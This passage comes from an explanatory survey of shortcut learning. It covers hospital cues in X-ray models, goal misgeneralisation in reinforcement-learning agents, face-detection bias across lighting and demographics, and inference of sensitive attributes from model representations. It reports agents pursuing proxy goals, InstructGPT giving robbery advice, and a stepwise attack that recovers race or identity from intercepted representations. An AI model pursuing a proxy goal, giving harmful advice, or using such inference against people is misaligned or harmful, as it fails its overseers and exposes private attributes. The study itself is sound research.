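| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on data from the hospitals they were trained on, but they did no better on data from Indiana. When the disease was equally common at the training hospitals, the networks scored nearly the same on both. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, because the researchers changed how strongly it predicted the diagnosis while keeping the size of the training sets and the overall amount of disease constant.

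A separate network, trained to identify the source of an image, did so correctly for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But most regions of an NIH image were enough alone to identify it as NIH's, so cropping out the token would not have hidden the source.

Using data from a single hospital would not have removed the problem either. A network could correctly identify whether each portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers noticed the difference in scanners only when they looked through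 the images by hand.

The Indiana results are imprecise because that source had only 39 images with pneumonia. The labels also differed between hospitals, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted reports as positive even if they mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Pooling the data may still have helped, since the network trained on both sources did better in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on NIH (0.725) or Mount Sinai (0.756) alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

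Testing at another hospital would not expose every proxy. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model could learn to detect the tube and score well wherever hospitals use one, yet miss newly arrived patients, who have no tube yet and most need a diagnosis.

### Wolves in snow and tanks under cloud

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They deliberately chose wolf photographs with snow in them. The resulting classifier answered "wolf" when there was snow and "husky" when there was none, whatever the animal looked like, so the category it had learned was closer to "snow" than to "wolf".

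This result shows that a classifier can rely entirely on the background, but not how often that happens by accident, because the experimenters planted the cue. The hospital study is better evidence of the frequency, since nobody designed the differences between the scanners.

The most famous story is probably not true. In Fraser's (1998) version, an army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did well on the original photographs but gave random answers on new ones. Somebody eventually noticed that all the tank photographs were taken on a cloudy day and all the others on a sunny day, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Fraser warned that the story might be apocryphal, and a 1992 version quoted in the online essay *Detecting Tanks* already called it a legend.

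The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later said that he was the source of the story. By his account, he attended a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks, and suggested from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. In his version, the tanks were in the sunny picture, not the cloudy one. The talk probably took place in the 1960s, and there is no record of anyone testing his suggestion. The story illustrates the problem well, but the X-ray study is better evidence.

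### Agents that learn the wrong goal

A program that acts can also learn a proxy. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward that reflects how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent's parameters to increase the total reward. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent remains competent in a new situation but uses that competence for something other than the intended goal. Shah and colleagues call a task the agent's "goal" if the agent's behaviour can be viewed as performing that task well. Their definition does not require the agent to want anything or to contain a representation of the goal.

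In the main example, an agent moves around a simulated landscape with obstacles and five coloured spheres. It gains reward for visiting the spheres in a certain order, which it does not know at the start, and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner program sometimes led it to the spheres in the correct order, but might drop out partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

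The researchers then replaced this expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though its inputs included the rewards it had just received, which gave it the information it needed to stop. In a comparison test, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. This was a loss of competence rather than goal misgeneralisation, and it hurt the agent's score much less than competently following the anti-expert did.

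In training, every partner was an expert, so visiting the spheres in the right order and following the partner earned the same reward. Training also required the agent to predict the partner's relative position, which may have made following easier to learn.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a simpler case in the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

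The agent still picked up many coins because they often lay in its path, so a fair test needs a baseline that ignores the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and such a baseline got it in 55.50%. Even this small difference might come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score.

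When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about 55% of the time in those levels, it loses less than 1% of the reward available across training, so even a small penalty can be enough to change what an agent learns. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

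Exceptions don't always work so quickly. In a maze game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could be, but the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. An agent that heads for the corner does almost as well when the cheese is one square away from it, which may explain why the agent learned so little from these exceptions.

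*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a more systematic way to find useful exceptions. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. Training on high-regret levels favours situations where pursuing the proxy does not achieve the true goal, such as a level with the coin halfway along. These levels serve the same purpose as hard negatives in training a face detector. The paper reports that the method helps reduce goal misgeneralisation.

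Brown and Young (2026) report in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that the proxy an agent learns depends on its whole training history. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then had each agent choose between pairs of objects. The preferences were fairly consistent, in that scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the favoured object in 90% of the others. Shape usually mattered more than colour. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, however, an agent trained to find a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

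Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage survived the second, even when the new target did not share the old feature. Retraining an agent on a better goal may therefore leave some of the old one in place.

### Wrong goals and wrong rewards

Goal misgeneralisation differs from a badly specified reward, where designers reward the agent for something they don't want. If the designers of the coin game had awarded points for distance travelled to the right, an agent that ran past the coin would have done what they rewarded. But in the experiments, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin. The reward was right, but the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that learned to reach the end also collected the coin.

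Designers can tell the two problems apart by applying the original reward to the agent's behaviour in the new situation. The agent that followed the anti-expert lost points for it, so the reward correctly penalised the behaviour. If the agent had gained points, the fault would have been in the reward. The two problems need different fixes. A wrong reward has to be corrected, because more varied training with the same reward would only teach the unwanted behaviour more thoroughly.

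The distinction is harder to draw when the reward comes from human judgements. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It still gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. Perhaps training included too few harmful questions to distinguish "be informative" from "be informative unless it does harm". But the developers had told raters to put helpfulness first, so some may have preferred harmful answers, which would mean the training signal itself was wrong. Both faults can also occur together.

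Most of these demonstrations come from small games, and researchers built many of them to produce the failure. The expert-following agent is an exception because it came from an earlier project with a different purpose. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their examples reveal little about how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice.

### Retraining only the last layer

Designers who know which cue a network relies on may not need to train the whole network again. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that replacing the final layer is enough. For a face detector that relies on indoor backgrounds, the procedure would be as follows:

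1. Train the network on the full dataset in the usual way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, so that each photograph keeps the same representation.
3. Collect a smaller set in which the cue and the label are separate, with equal numbers of faces indoors, faces outdoors, empty rooms and empty landscapes.
4. Train a new last layer on the representations of those photographs.
5. Test the result on each of the four groups separately, using photographs from outside both training sets.

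Like a linear probe, the last layer has one weight for each number in the representation. That may be only a few hundred weights, so the second dataset can be much smaller than the first.

An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose the representation has two useful numbers. The first, $a$, is +1 if the earlier layers find facial features and −1 if they don't, and it disagrees with the label on 2% of the training photographs. The second, $b$, is +1 indoors and −1 outdoors, and it disagrees with the label on 1%. If faces and empty scenes are equally common and the mismatches are independent, the lowest loss comes from weighting each number by the logarithm of its odds of being right:

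$$z = \ln\frac{0.98}{0.02}\,a + \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01}\,b \approx 3.89\,a + 4.60\,b$$

Whenever the two numbers point to different answers, the background number determines the output. A face outdoors usually gives $z \approx -0.7$, which is a probability of about 0.33, so the detector outputs "no face". It scores 99% on the original mix of photographs but finds none of the faces outdoors.

In the balanced set, $b$ carries no information, so its weight falls to zero and the score becomes $z \approx 3.89\,a$. The detector is then right on 98% of each group, including faces outdoors. Its accuracy on the original mix falls from 99% to 98% because it no longer uses a cue that worked there. Balancing the hospitals had a similar effect in the pneumonia study, where the researchers trained whole networks. Performance was lower on data from familiar sources, but it stayed at about that level on data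 from Indiana.

The repair works only if the earlier layers computed $a$, because a new last layer can use only what the representation contains. In the earlier experiment with digits above vehicles, the networks' answers did not depend on the vehicles at all. If their representations also contained no information about the vehicles, no choice of last-layer weights could recover it.

The designers must also know the cue and record it for every photograph in the second set. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) is part of a line of work that tries to avoid the need for those records. Even a well-balanced set can contain a new proxy. If all its outdoor faces are in sunshine, the new last layer may learn to rely on sunlight.

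### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Designers of a face detector can list the cues it might plausibly use and check them, because it has only one task. A vision-language model can be given any question about an image, and the wording of the question can itself act as a cue. Chen and colleagues tested six vision models, three of which could generate text, on sorting face-like regions of objects into "human", "animal", "cartoon", "alien" or "other". Where human annotators had read the face as non-human, three of the six models classified between 45% and 56% of the regions as "human".

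To test whether those answers depended on the face, the researchers made three controls from each photograph: a piece of the background, the same region cut into an 8 × 8 grid and shuffled, and a flat patch of the region's average colour. The table gives the share of "human" answers from three of the models on 400 photographs.

| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Flat colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
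| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column. But LLaVA-1.5 gave the answer less often without the face-like arrangement, so it had learned something like a broad category of faces. Qwen2-VL gave the answer for every patch of plain colour, and when the researchers asked it to describe 20 such patches, it described a person in all 20.

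These figures come from a question that defined the categories as kinds of face, such as "a human face". When the question gave only the category names, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 11.0% of the face-like regions and 16.8% of the backgrounds, so it no longer gave that answer more often for the face-like regions. Qwen2-VL no longer gave it for any of the flat patches. A model's learned category can therefore change with the question, even when the image stays the same. The study used small versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, with about 7 billion and 2 billion parameters respectively, and the results may not apply to the leading systems of 2026.

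*Escaping the SpuriVerse* reports that fine-tuning models on synthetic examples reduced their reliance on misleading associations that were absent from those examples. Overall performance fell, however, much as accuracy on the original mix did in the last-layer example.

Somebody still has to find the associations. *SPELUNKA* (October 2026) describes vision-language models as still prone to misleading correlations. It notes that earlier search methods look for groups of images on which a model does badly at a defined task, so they don't help when there is no clear measure of success. It proposes a method that searches for associations without a defined task and gives them labels that people can understand.

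## Learning only part of the category

A face detector can miss people in dim light for several reasons. Poorly lit faces may be rare in the training data. The camera also captures less detail in dim light. And the usual training loss is an average over all photographs, so errors on a small group of them have little effect on it. These causes need different remedies, and a low score in dim light isn't enough to identify which one is responsible.

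### What the camera fails to record

Each pixel of a camera's sensor counts photons, the particles of light that reach it. The count varies by chance, typically by about the square root of its average. Suppose that in good light a pixel on somebody's cheek collects 10,000 photons and a pixel in the eye socket collects 6,000. The difference is 4,000 and its random variation is about $\sqrt{16{,}000}$, or 126, so the signal is 32 times the noise. If the average counts in good light are $a$ and $b$, and the light falls to a fraction $t$ of its former level, the ratio of signal to noise becomes

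$$\frac{t(a-b)}{\sqrt{t(a+b)}} = \sqrt{t}\,\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}}$$

With a hundredth of the light the ratio is 3.2. With a ten-thousandth it is 0.32, and chance variation hides the difference between any two single pixels. The sensor's electronics also add noise, so real cameras do somewhat worse.

Brightening the photograph afterwards doesn't improve the signal-to-noise ratio, because it multiplies the signal and the noise equally. Averaging over 100 neighbouring pixels raises the ratio tenfold but blurs fine detail. A convolutional network can learn to do this averaging, since its filters compute weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, but doing so does little to reduce its training error if nearly all its training photographs are clean.

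Most image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. If a face is so dark that the camera rounds every pixel in it to 0, no model can find it. Too much light also removes detail. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) studied face recognition, which compares two photographs to judge whether they show the same person, using mugshots of white and African American women. In 40% of the white women's photographs whose brightness clustered around a single value, at least a quarter of the facial skin was close to pure white, which hid facial features.

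The recognition system gave lower similarity scores to pairs of photographs of the same white woman than to pairs of the same African American woman. When Pangelinan and colleagues compared only pairs with more widely spread brightness, the gap between the two groups shrank by up to 57.6%. They used the same system for both comparisons, so much of the gap seems to have come from the photographs. But they selected pairs instead of photographing the same women again in better light, and the selected pairs may have differed in other ways.

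For dim photographs, let $R(f)$ be a detector's error rate and $R^*$ the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve with the same files. Then

$$R(f) = R^* + \big(R(f) - R^*\big)$$

The camera is responsible for $R^*$, and the rest is a failure of learning. Designers can't calculate $R^*$ for real photographs, but they can estimate it roughly by asking people to look at the files. The hypothetical detector in the earlier test missed 40 of 100 dim faces. If people found 90 of the 100 without raising many false alarms, at least 30 of the faces the detector missed would be visible in the files. Software might still be able to detect the other 10, because it can sometimes average out noise that hides a face from people.

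Gurkan and Suchow (2021), in *Evaluation of Human and Machine Face Detection*, compared how well people and machines detect faces in images of people with unusual appearances. They collected 1,000 images of people with genetic disorders, severe injuries, body modifications, or clothing and ornaments that are rare in face datasets. Nine detectors generalised poorly to these images, and one older method, Viola-Jones, found only 34% of the faces. Human annotators scored 95%. The images were clear and high-resolution, and the faces were unobstructed, so poor visibility probably did not cause the detectors' failures.

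The 95% partly measures agreement, because Gurkan and Suchow scored each annotator against the median of all the annotators' boxes. The annotators agreed least about women in burkas. Some drew a box around the visible part of the face and others around the whole face as they imagined it, so the intended category itself was unclear.

### How averaging hides a small slice

Suppose dim faces make up 2% of the training photographs, and training could arrive at either of two rules. Rule A misses 40% of the dim faces. Rule B finds all of them but makes mistakes on an extra 1% of the other photographs. The added error is

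$$\text{A: } 0.02 \times 40 = 0.8 \text{ points} \qquad \text{B: } 0.98 \times 1 = 0.98 \text{ points}$$

Training that minimises average error would produce rule A, because one extra point of error on the other photographs raises the average as much as 49 extra points on the dim faces.

If $\pi$ is the share of dim faces, rule B has the lower average error when $0.4\pi > 0.01(1-\pi)$, or when $\pi$ is above about 2.4%. If a set of 10,000 photographs includes 200 dim faces, adding 50 more dim faces would be enough to give rule B the lower error, because rule A would then make 100 extra mistakes and rule B would make 98.

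The calculation assumes that the detector can't do well on both slices. That may be true of a small network, in which any filter sensitive enough to pick up a faint face also responds to shadows. A larger network might have room for separate features for dark scenes, in which case learning both slices would lower the average loss. But with only 200 examples, it might memorise those photographs instead of learning what they have in common, and so could still fail on new dim faces.

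In *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022) found that the training images in WIDER FACE, a dataset used to train many face detectors, are skewed towards normal lighting and typical poses. They concluded that this also skews the detectors' performance. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing detectors trained on better-lit and worse-lit images.

### Audits of commercial and academic detectors

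The largest audits of lighting and demographic gaps are from 2021 and 2022. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) tested systems from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on 66,662 photographs from four datasets (Adience, Casual Conversations, MIAP and UTKFace). They applied 15 kinds of simulated corruption to each photograph, including noise, blur, snow and altered contrast, at five levels of severity. Including the originals, this produced 5,066,312 images.

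The datasets didn't mark where every face was, so the researchers treated each system's face count on the original photograph as correct. If the count changed after they damaged the photograph, they recorded an error. The audit therefore measures how easily damage disrupts a detector. It doesn't count a face missed both before and after the damage as an error. On 772 photographs that the researchers labelled by hand, this measure correlated closely with a standard one (0.91).

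Casual Conversations, a set of videos of actors, was the only dataset with labels for lighting and skin type. Damage caused errors in 12.5% of the dim images and 7.8% of the bright ones. The odds of an error, meaning the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't, were about 0.143 in dim light and 0.085 in bright light. This gives an odds ratio of 1.69, where 1 would mean no difference.

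Added noise and some kinds of simulated weather raised errors much more in dim images than in bright ones, while many other corruptions did not. This is consistent with dim images recording fewer photons, since the same amount of noise does more damage to a weaker signal.

Errors were also more common for people with darker skin, at 9.7% compared with 8.5% for lighter skin. Darker-skinned men aged 19 to 45 had 35% more errors than lighter-skinned men of the same age. Error rates varied with age in all four datasets. The odds of an error were 1.31 times as high for the oldest group as for the youngest in Adience, and 1.38 times as high in MIAP. Men had slightly higher error rates than women in three datasets (19.8% compared with 18.8% in Adience, for example), and there was no significant difference in UTKFace.

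The gaps between groups were smaller in dim light:

| Odds ratio for errors, Casual Conversations | Bright light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Darker skin compared with lighter skin | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Men compared with women | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Ages 45–64 compared with ages 19–45 | 1.15 | 1.08 |

In dim light, error rates rose for everyone, including darker-skinned people, and they rose proportionally more for the groups that had done better in bright light. The overall error rates for darker and lighter skin give an odds ratio of about 1.16, which is higher than the ratio in either bright or dim light alone. This is possibly because the darker-skinned actors appeared more often in dim videos, in which case lighting caused part of the apparent gap between skin types. Adjustments for age and gender might also explain the difference.

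Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) extended the audit to three academic detectors (MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face) in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*. They also scored the detectors by average precision instead of face counts, but still compared results with the output on the undamaged image. All six detectors were less robust for darker-skinned people, and all except YOLO5Face were less robust in dim light. The difference in precision between skin types fell to zero in dim images. Damage disrupted detection more for men than for women in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset.

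The commercial systems had no consistent advantage over the academic ones in how equally they treated groups, although their makers had far greater resources. The two audits used the same photographs, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first, and neither investigated causes.

### Missed faces and loosely drawn boxes

Mittal and colleagues tested detectors on ordinary photographs without added damage. They collected 1,200 images from the web, called the set F2LA, and labelled each of its 1,774 faces for ten attributes, including gender, skin tone and lighting. They used 288 of the faces for testing.

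To count a face as found, they compared the detector's box $A$ with the annotator's box $B$ by intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. The table uses a threshold of 0.6.

| Detector | Women found | Men found | Spread across skin tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 70.9% | 56.2% | 8.4 points |
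| BlazeFace | 53.0% | 44.4% | 5.9 points |
| RetinaFace | 86.3% | 79.9% | 7.0 points |

The last column is the standard deviation of the detection rates across skin tones. It measures how unequal the rates are but doesn't identify the skin tone with the lowest rate, which differed between detectors. With so few test faces, a gender gap as small as RetinaFace's could be due to chance.

The detectors had found some of the men who were counted as missed. When Mittal and colleagues looked at the images, they found that RetinaFace and a fourth detector, DSFD, had drawn good, tight boxes, while the annotators had drawn loose ones. If an annotator's box is 1.3 times as wide and 1.3 times as tall as a correct box inside it, the IoU is $1/1.69$, or about 0.59, and the face counts as missed. One of the loosely labelled images contained several small male faces, which lowered the score for men.

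Mittal and colleagues also report that brightly lit faces were easier to detect than dim ones, but the evidence is thin. All four detectors' scores on bright faces are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that the test set may have contained only 14 such faces, too few for a reliable comparison.

### Which gaps persist in 2025 and 2026

A newer dataset lets researchers measure demographic gaps with some of the other differences between photographs removed. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of the people in 16,256 images from WIDER FACE. They excluded images with extremely blurred, hidden or tiny faces and matched the difficulty of the test images across groups. They then trained YOLOv5, a widely used detector, on all the ethnic groups and again with one group left out.

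When the training data included every group, recall was clearly lowest for Black people's faces. The table gives recall after the researchers removed a group from the training data, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the standard deviation across groups, which was 0.024 with every group included.

| Group left out of training | Asian | Black | Indian | White | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
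| Asian | 0.920 | 0.857 | 0.915 | 0.895 | 0.025 |
| Black | 0.911 | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.900 | 0.033 |
| Indian | 0.908 | 0.865 | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.021 |

The detector's recall for Black faces was two to three points lower when the training set excluded them than when it excluded another group. Even when they were included, the detector found Black faces less often than those of any other group. White people make up about 71% of the dataset, but recall for their faces was slightly lower than for those of Asian and Indian people, so a group's share of the data is a poor predictor of how well a detector finds its members.

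Sex mattered less. The detector found 76.0% of women's faces and 73.0% of men's, and most of the older tests also showed higher recall for women. When Moussi and colleagues removed women from the training data, recall for women fell to 74.5% while recall for men hardly changed. This narrowed the gap, so the detector would have counted as an improvement if judged on equality alone.

The labels in this recent measurement all came from one annotator's judgement, and the model design it tested, YOLOv5, dates from 2020. In Sony AI's FHIBE, a dataset of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, the people pictured instead reported their own ancestry, age and pronouns. They also gave consent and were paid, according to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the dataset to test models on eight specialised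 vision tasks, including face detection, and on answering questions about images. They report lower performance for older people and call this previously undocumented, although Dooley and colleagues had found it in face detection in 2021.

FHIBE also has separate labels for a person's natural skin tone and for how it appears in the photograph, according to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025). A researcher could compare the two to separate the effect of a person's skin from the effect of the exposure. The dataset's lighting labels are less useful for the dim-light problem because they record the light's direction, not its strength.

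Recent measurements still show gaps by skin colour, sex and age, though the sex gap is the smallest and least certain. The evidence on dim light is older. Moussi and colleagues scored their detector by ethnicity and sex but not by lighting, so the best large-scale measurements of the effect of dim light are still the 2021 and 2022 audits, which don't cover current commercial systems.

### Training for the worst slice

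Designers who know which slice a detector handles badly can change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$. Suppose rule A gets 1% of the other photographs wrong and rule B gets 2% wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use error rates in place of losses.

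| | Dim faces (2%) | Other photographs (98%) | Average error | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 40% | 1% | 1.78% | 40% |
| Rule B | 0% | 2% | 1.96% | 2% |

Ordinary training would select rule A because its average error is 0.18 percentage points lower, but group DRO would select rule B because its error on the worst group is 2% rather than 40%.

In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and repeats three steps:

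1. Calculate the current loss on each group.
2. Multiply each weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the weighted sum $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$.

Groups with high losses gain weight. Suppose the two groups start with equal weights, $\eta$ is 1, and the losses stay at 0.40 for dim faces and 0.01 for the other group. Dim faces then have about 60% of the weight after one round and 98% after ten. In practice, the loss on dim faces would fall as their weight grew, so the weights would shift more slowly.

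Group DRO can backfire if the camera has lost the information needed to detect a face. Suppose 30% of the dim faces are indistinguishable from an empty dark scene. A reasonable detector would miss those faces and err on 1% of the other photographs, so its worst-group error would be 30%. A detector that reported a face in every dark photograph would miss no dim faces. If its false alarms brought the error on the other photographs to 20%, group DRO would favor it because its worst-group error would be lower. To prevent this, designers can put dark scenes without people in the same group as the dim faces, so that false alarms there raise that group's loss. They can also compare each group's loss with an estimate of the lowest achievable loss, so that training doesn't keep adding weight to a group that can't improve.

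A large network can also memorise its training photographs, including the 200 dim faces. Its loss is then almost zero on all of them, so no group stands out as the worst, even if the network fails on new dim faces. Designers have to limit memorisation, for example by stopping training early, and then judge the model by its worst group on held-out photographs. They also have to name the groups in advance, so a detector trained to do well in dim light could still miss people in profile.

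### Whether balanced data are enough

A simpler remedy is to collect equal numbers of photographs from every group. In the example, if half the photographs were dim faces, rule A's average error would be 20.5% and rule B's would be 1%, so ordinary training would produce rule B. But equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy, because some groups may be harder to learn or have less informative photographs.

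Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on face recognition in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. They built training sets of 5,000 people with 18 images each and varied how many people came from each of the dataset's four categories (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian). The trained systems then judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person.

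| Share of training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean accuracy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each category | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.53 |
| 30% African, 23.3% from each other category | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.24 |

The skewed set gave more equal results at the same average accuracy. Gwilliam and colleagues conclude that balance can contribute to equal results but is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for them.

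In this comparison, the balanced system may have turned out unusually unequal by chance, since copies of the same model can differ from one training run to the next. The researchers tried 22 mixtures close to the balanced one, and 21 of them had a lower variance, including mixtures with extra Asian, Caucasian or Indian people. It is hard to see why small shifts in almost every direction would make a system fairer. The neighbouring mixtures had an average variance of about 11.4, so the real disadvantage of balance, if any, is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

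The experiments with a single category are more convincing because each was repeated five times. A system trained only on Asian faces correctly judged 71.8% of Asian pairs. The same kind of system scored 75.0% on those pairs when trained only on African faces, and 76.4% when trained only on Caucasian faces. Adding photographs of a group is therefore not always the best way to improve accuracy for that group. One possible reason is that, although the dataset was balanced by category, faces in the Asian and Indian training photographs were unusually large relative to the image.

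Balancing the training data also had mixed results in face detection. Mittal and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of one part of MTCNN on sets balanced by skin tone, age or gender. The spread in detection rates across skin tones fell from 8.4 to 5.6 points. Fine-tuning on the full, unbalanced set reduced it to 6.5, so most of the improvement didn't depend on balance. On the gender-balanced set, detection improved by more than 20 points for both women and men, but the gap between them grew slightly.

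The content of the extra photographs may matter as much as their number. Gwilliam and colleagues compared two ways of adding 12,500 images to one category, using either five more images of each person already in the dataset or ten images each of 1,250 new people. With one exception, adding images of the same people improved accuracy more. The equivalent for a detector that fails at dusk would be to photograph the same people again in worse light, although the experiment tested recognition rather than detection and did not vary the lighting.

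## Learning sensitive attributes that were not asked for

A face detector can be correct on every photograph and still produce a representation from which a probe can predict the person's gender. Gender, like race or health, is a sensitive attribute, meaning a fact about a person that can harm them if it is disclosed or used.

### Why surplus information survives training

Suppose the detector's last layer receives 256 numbers, $h$, and computes a single score, $w^\top h$. The loss depends on $h$ only through that score. A change to $h$ at right angles to $w$ leaves the score unchanged, and there are 255 independent directions for such changes. Two faces can differ along all of them without affecting the loss, so minimizing the loss does not require removing the differences.

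A face detector's layers can contain information about a person's sex that nobody asked for, because every layer computes its numbers from the photograph. The detector has to locate jaws, eyebrows and hairlines on all sorts of people. Features that respond to a jaw also tend to vary with its width, which differs on average between men and women. General features like these are useful for many tasks, including ones the designers did not have in mind.

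Some attributes also help with the task. A system that recognises individuals can rule out many candidates if it can tell men from women, so encoding gender may lower its loss. In the pneumonia study, knowing the hospital helped predict the diagnosis, and the networks used it as a shortcut.

### Race and identity in a gender classifier

Song and Shmatikov looked for surplus information in models trained on seven datasets. They trained a small network to classify gender on one of these, UTKFace, a set of more than 23,000 face images labeled for gender and race. Race and gender were almost unrelated in these images (0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1), so knowing a person's race would hardly have helped the network classify gender.

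They imagined a phone that runs most of a network and sends the representation to a server, which completes the calculation. This arrangement is supposed to protect privacy because the photograph never leaves the phone. An attacker who intercepts the representation proceeds as follows:

1. Collect other photographs of people whose race is known. In the experiments, this set was half the size of the training set.
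2. Run them through the same layers to get their representations.
3. Train a second network to predict race from a representation.
4. Apply it to the intercepted representation.

The table gives the results for five of the datasets. "Guessing" means always choosing the most common answer.

| Task the model was trained for | Attribute | Task accuracy | Attribute, guessing | Attribute, from representation |
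|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (UTKFace) | Race | 90.4% | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender (FaceScrub) | Which of 500 people | 98.8% | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Age of a tweet's author | Which of 151 authors | 76.2% | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 scene types | 91.4% | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Risk of death, from medical records | Age band | 84.3% | 16.0% | 32.5% |

Most strikingly, the gender classifier's representation could be used to identify the right person 33.7% of the time. Someone who knew only each person's gender could do so at most 2.8% of the time, by always guessing the most common man or the most common woman.

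Song and Shmatikov then trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and tested them on faces of four races. The attack still identified race 60.8% to 62.0% of the time, almost as often as before. A model's representation can therefore reveal an attribute that didn't vary in the training data. But this result also suggests that the network had not learned to distinguish races specifically, and that its general features also reflected racial differences. The attack was compared with guessing rather than with results from an untrained network, so these figures don't show how much of the information was due to training.

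### Repurposing the model

An attacker who has the model itself can convert it into one that predicts a sensitive attribute. Song and Shmatikov kept the convolutional layers of their image models, replaced the later layers, and fine-tuned the result on 2% to 10% as much data as the original training used. For comparison, they trained a network from scratch on the same small dataset.

With 2% of the data, the repurposed gender classifier was 4.7 percentage points better at predicting race than the network trained from scratch. For identity, the advantage was 7.0 points with 2% of the data and 15.1 points with 4%. On the medical records, the repurposed models did worse in three of the five comparisons, although the paper describes them as always better.

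Training a network to classify gender from faces produced features that also helped with race and identity. For faces, this is better evidence of learning than the attack on representations, because the comparison network started from random parameters. A company that deletes its training photographs still has those features in its trained network, which creates a difficulty for data-protection rules based on declared purposes.

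### Where and when the information appears

To find the layers responsible, Song and Shmatikov trained one network to predict gender and another to predict the sensitive attribute. They compared the networks layer by layer with a similarity score called linear CKA, which is high when two layers treat the same pairs of images as alike. The lower layers of the two networks were very similar, and became so very early in training. On FaceScrub, the upper layers were similar too.

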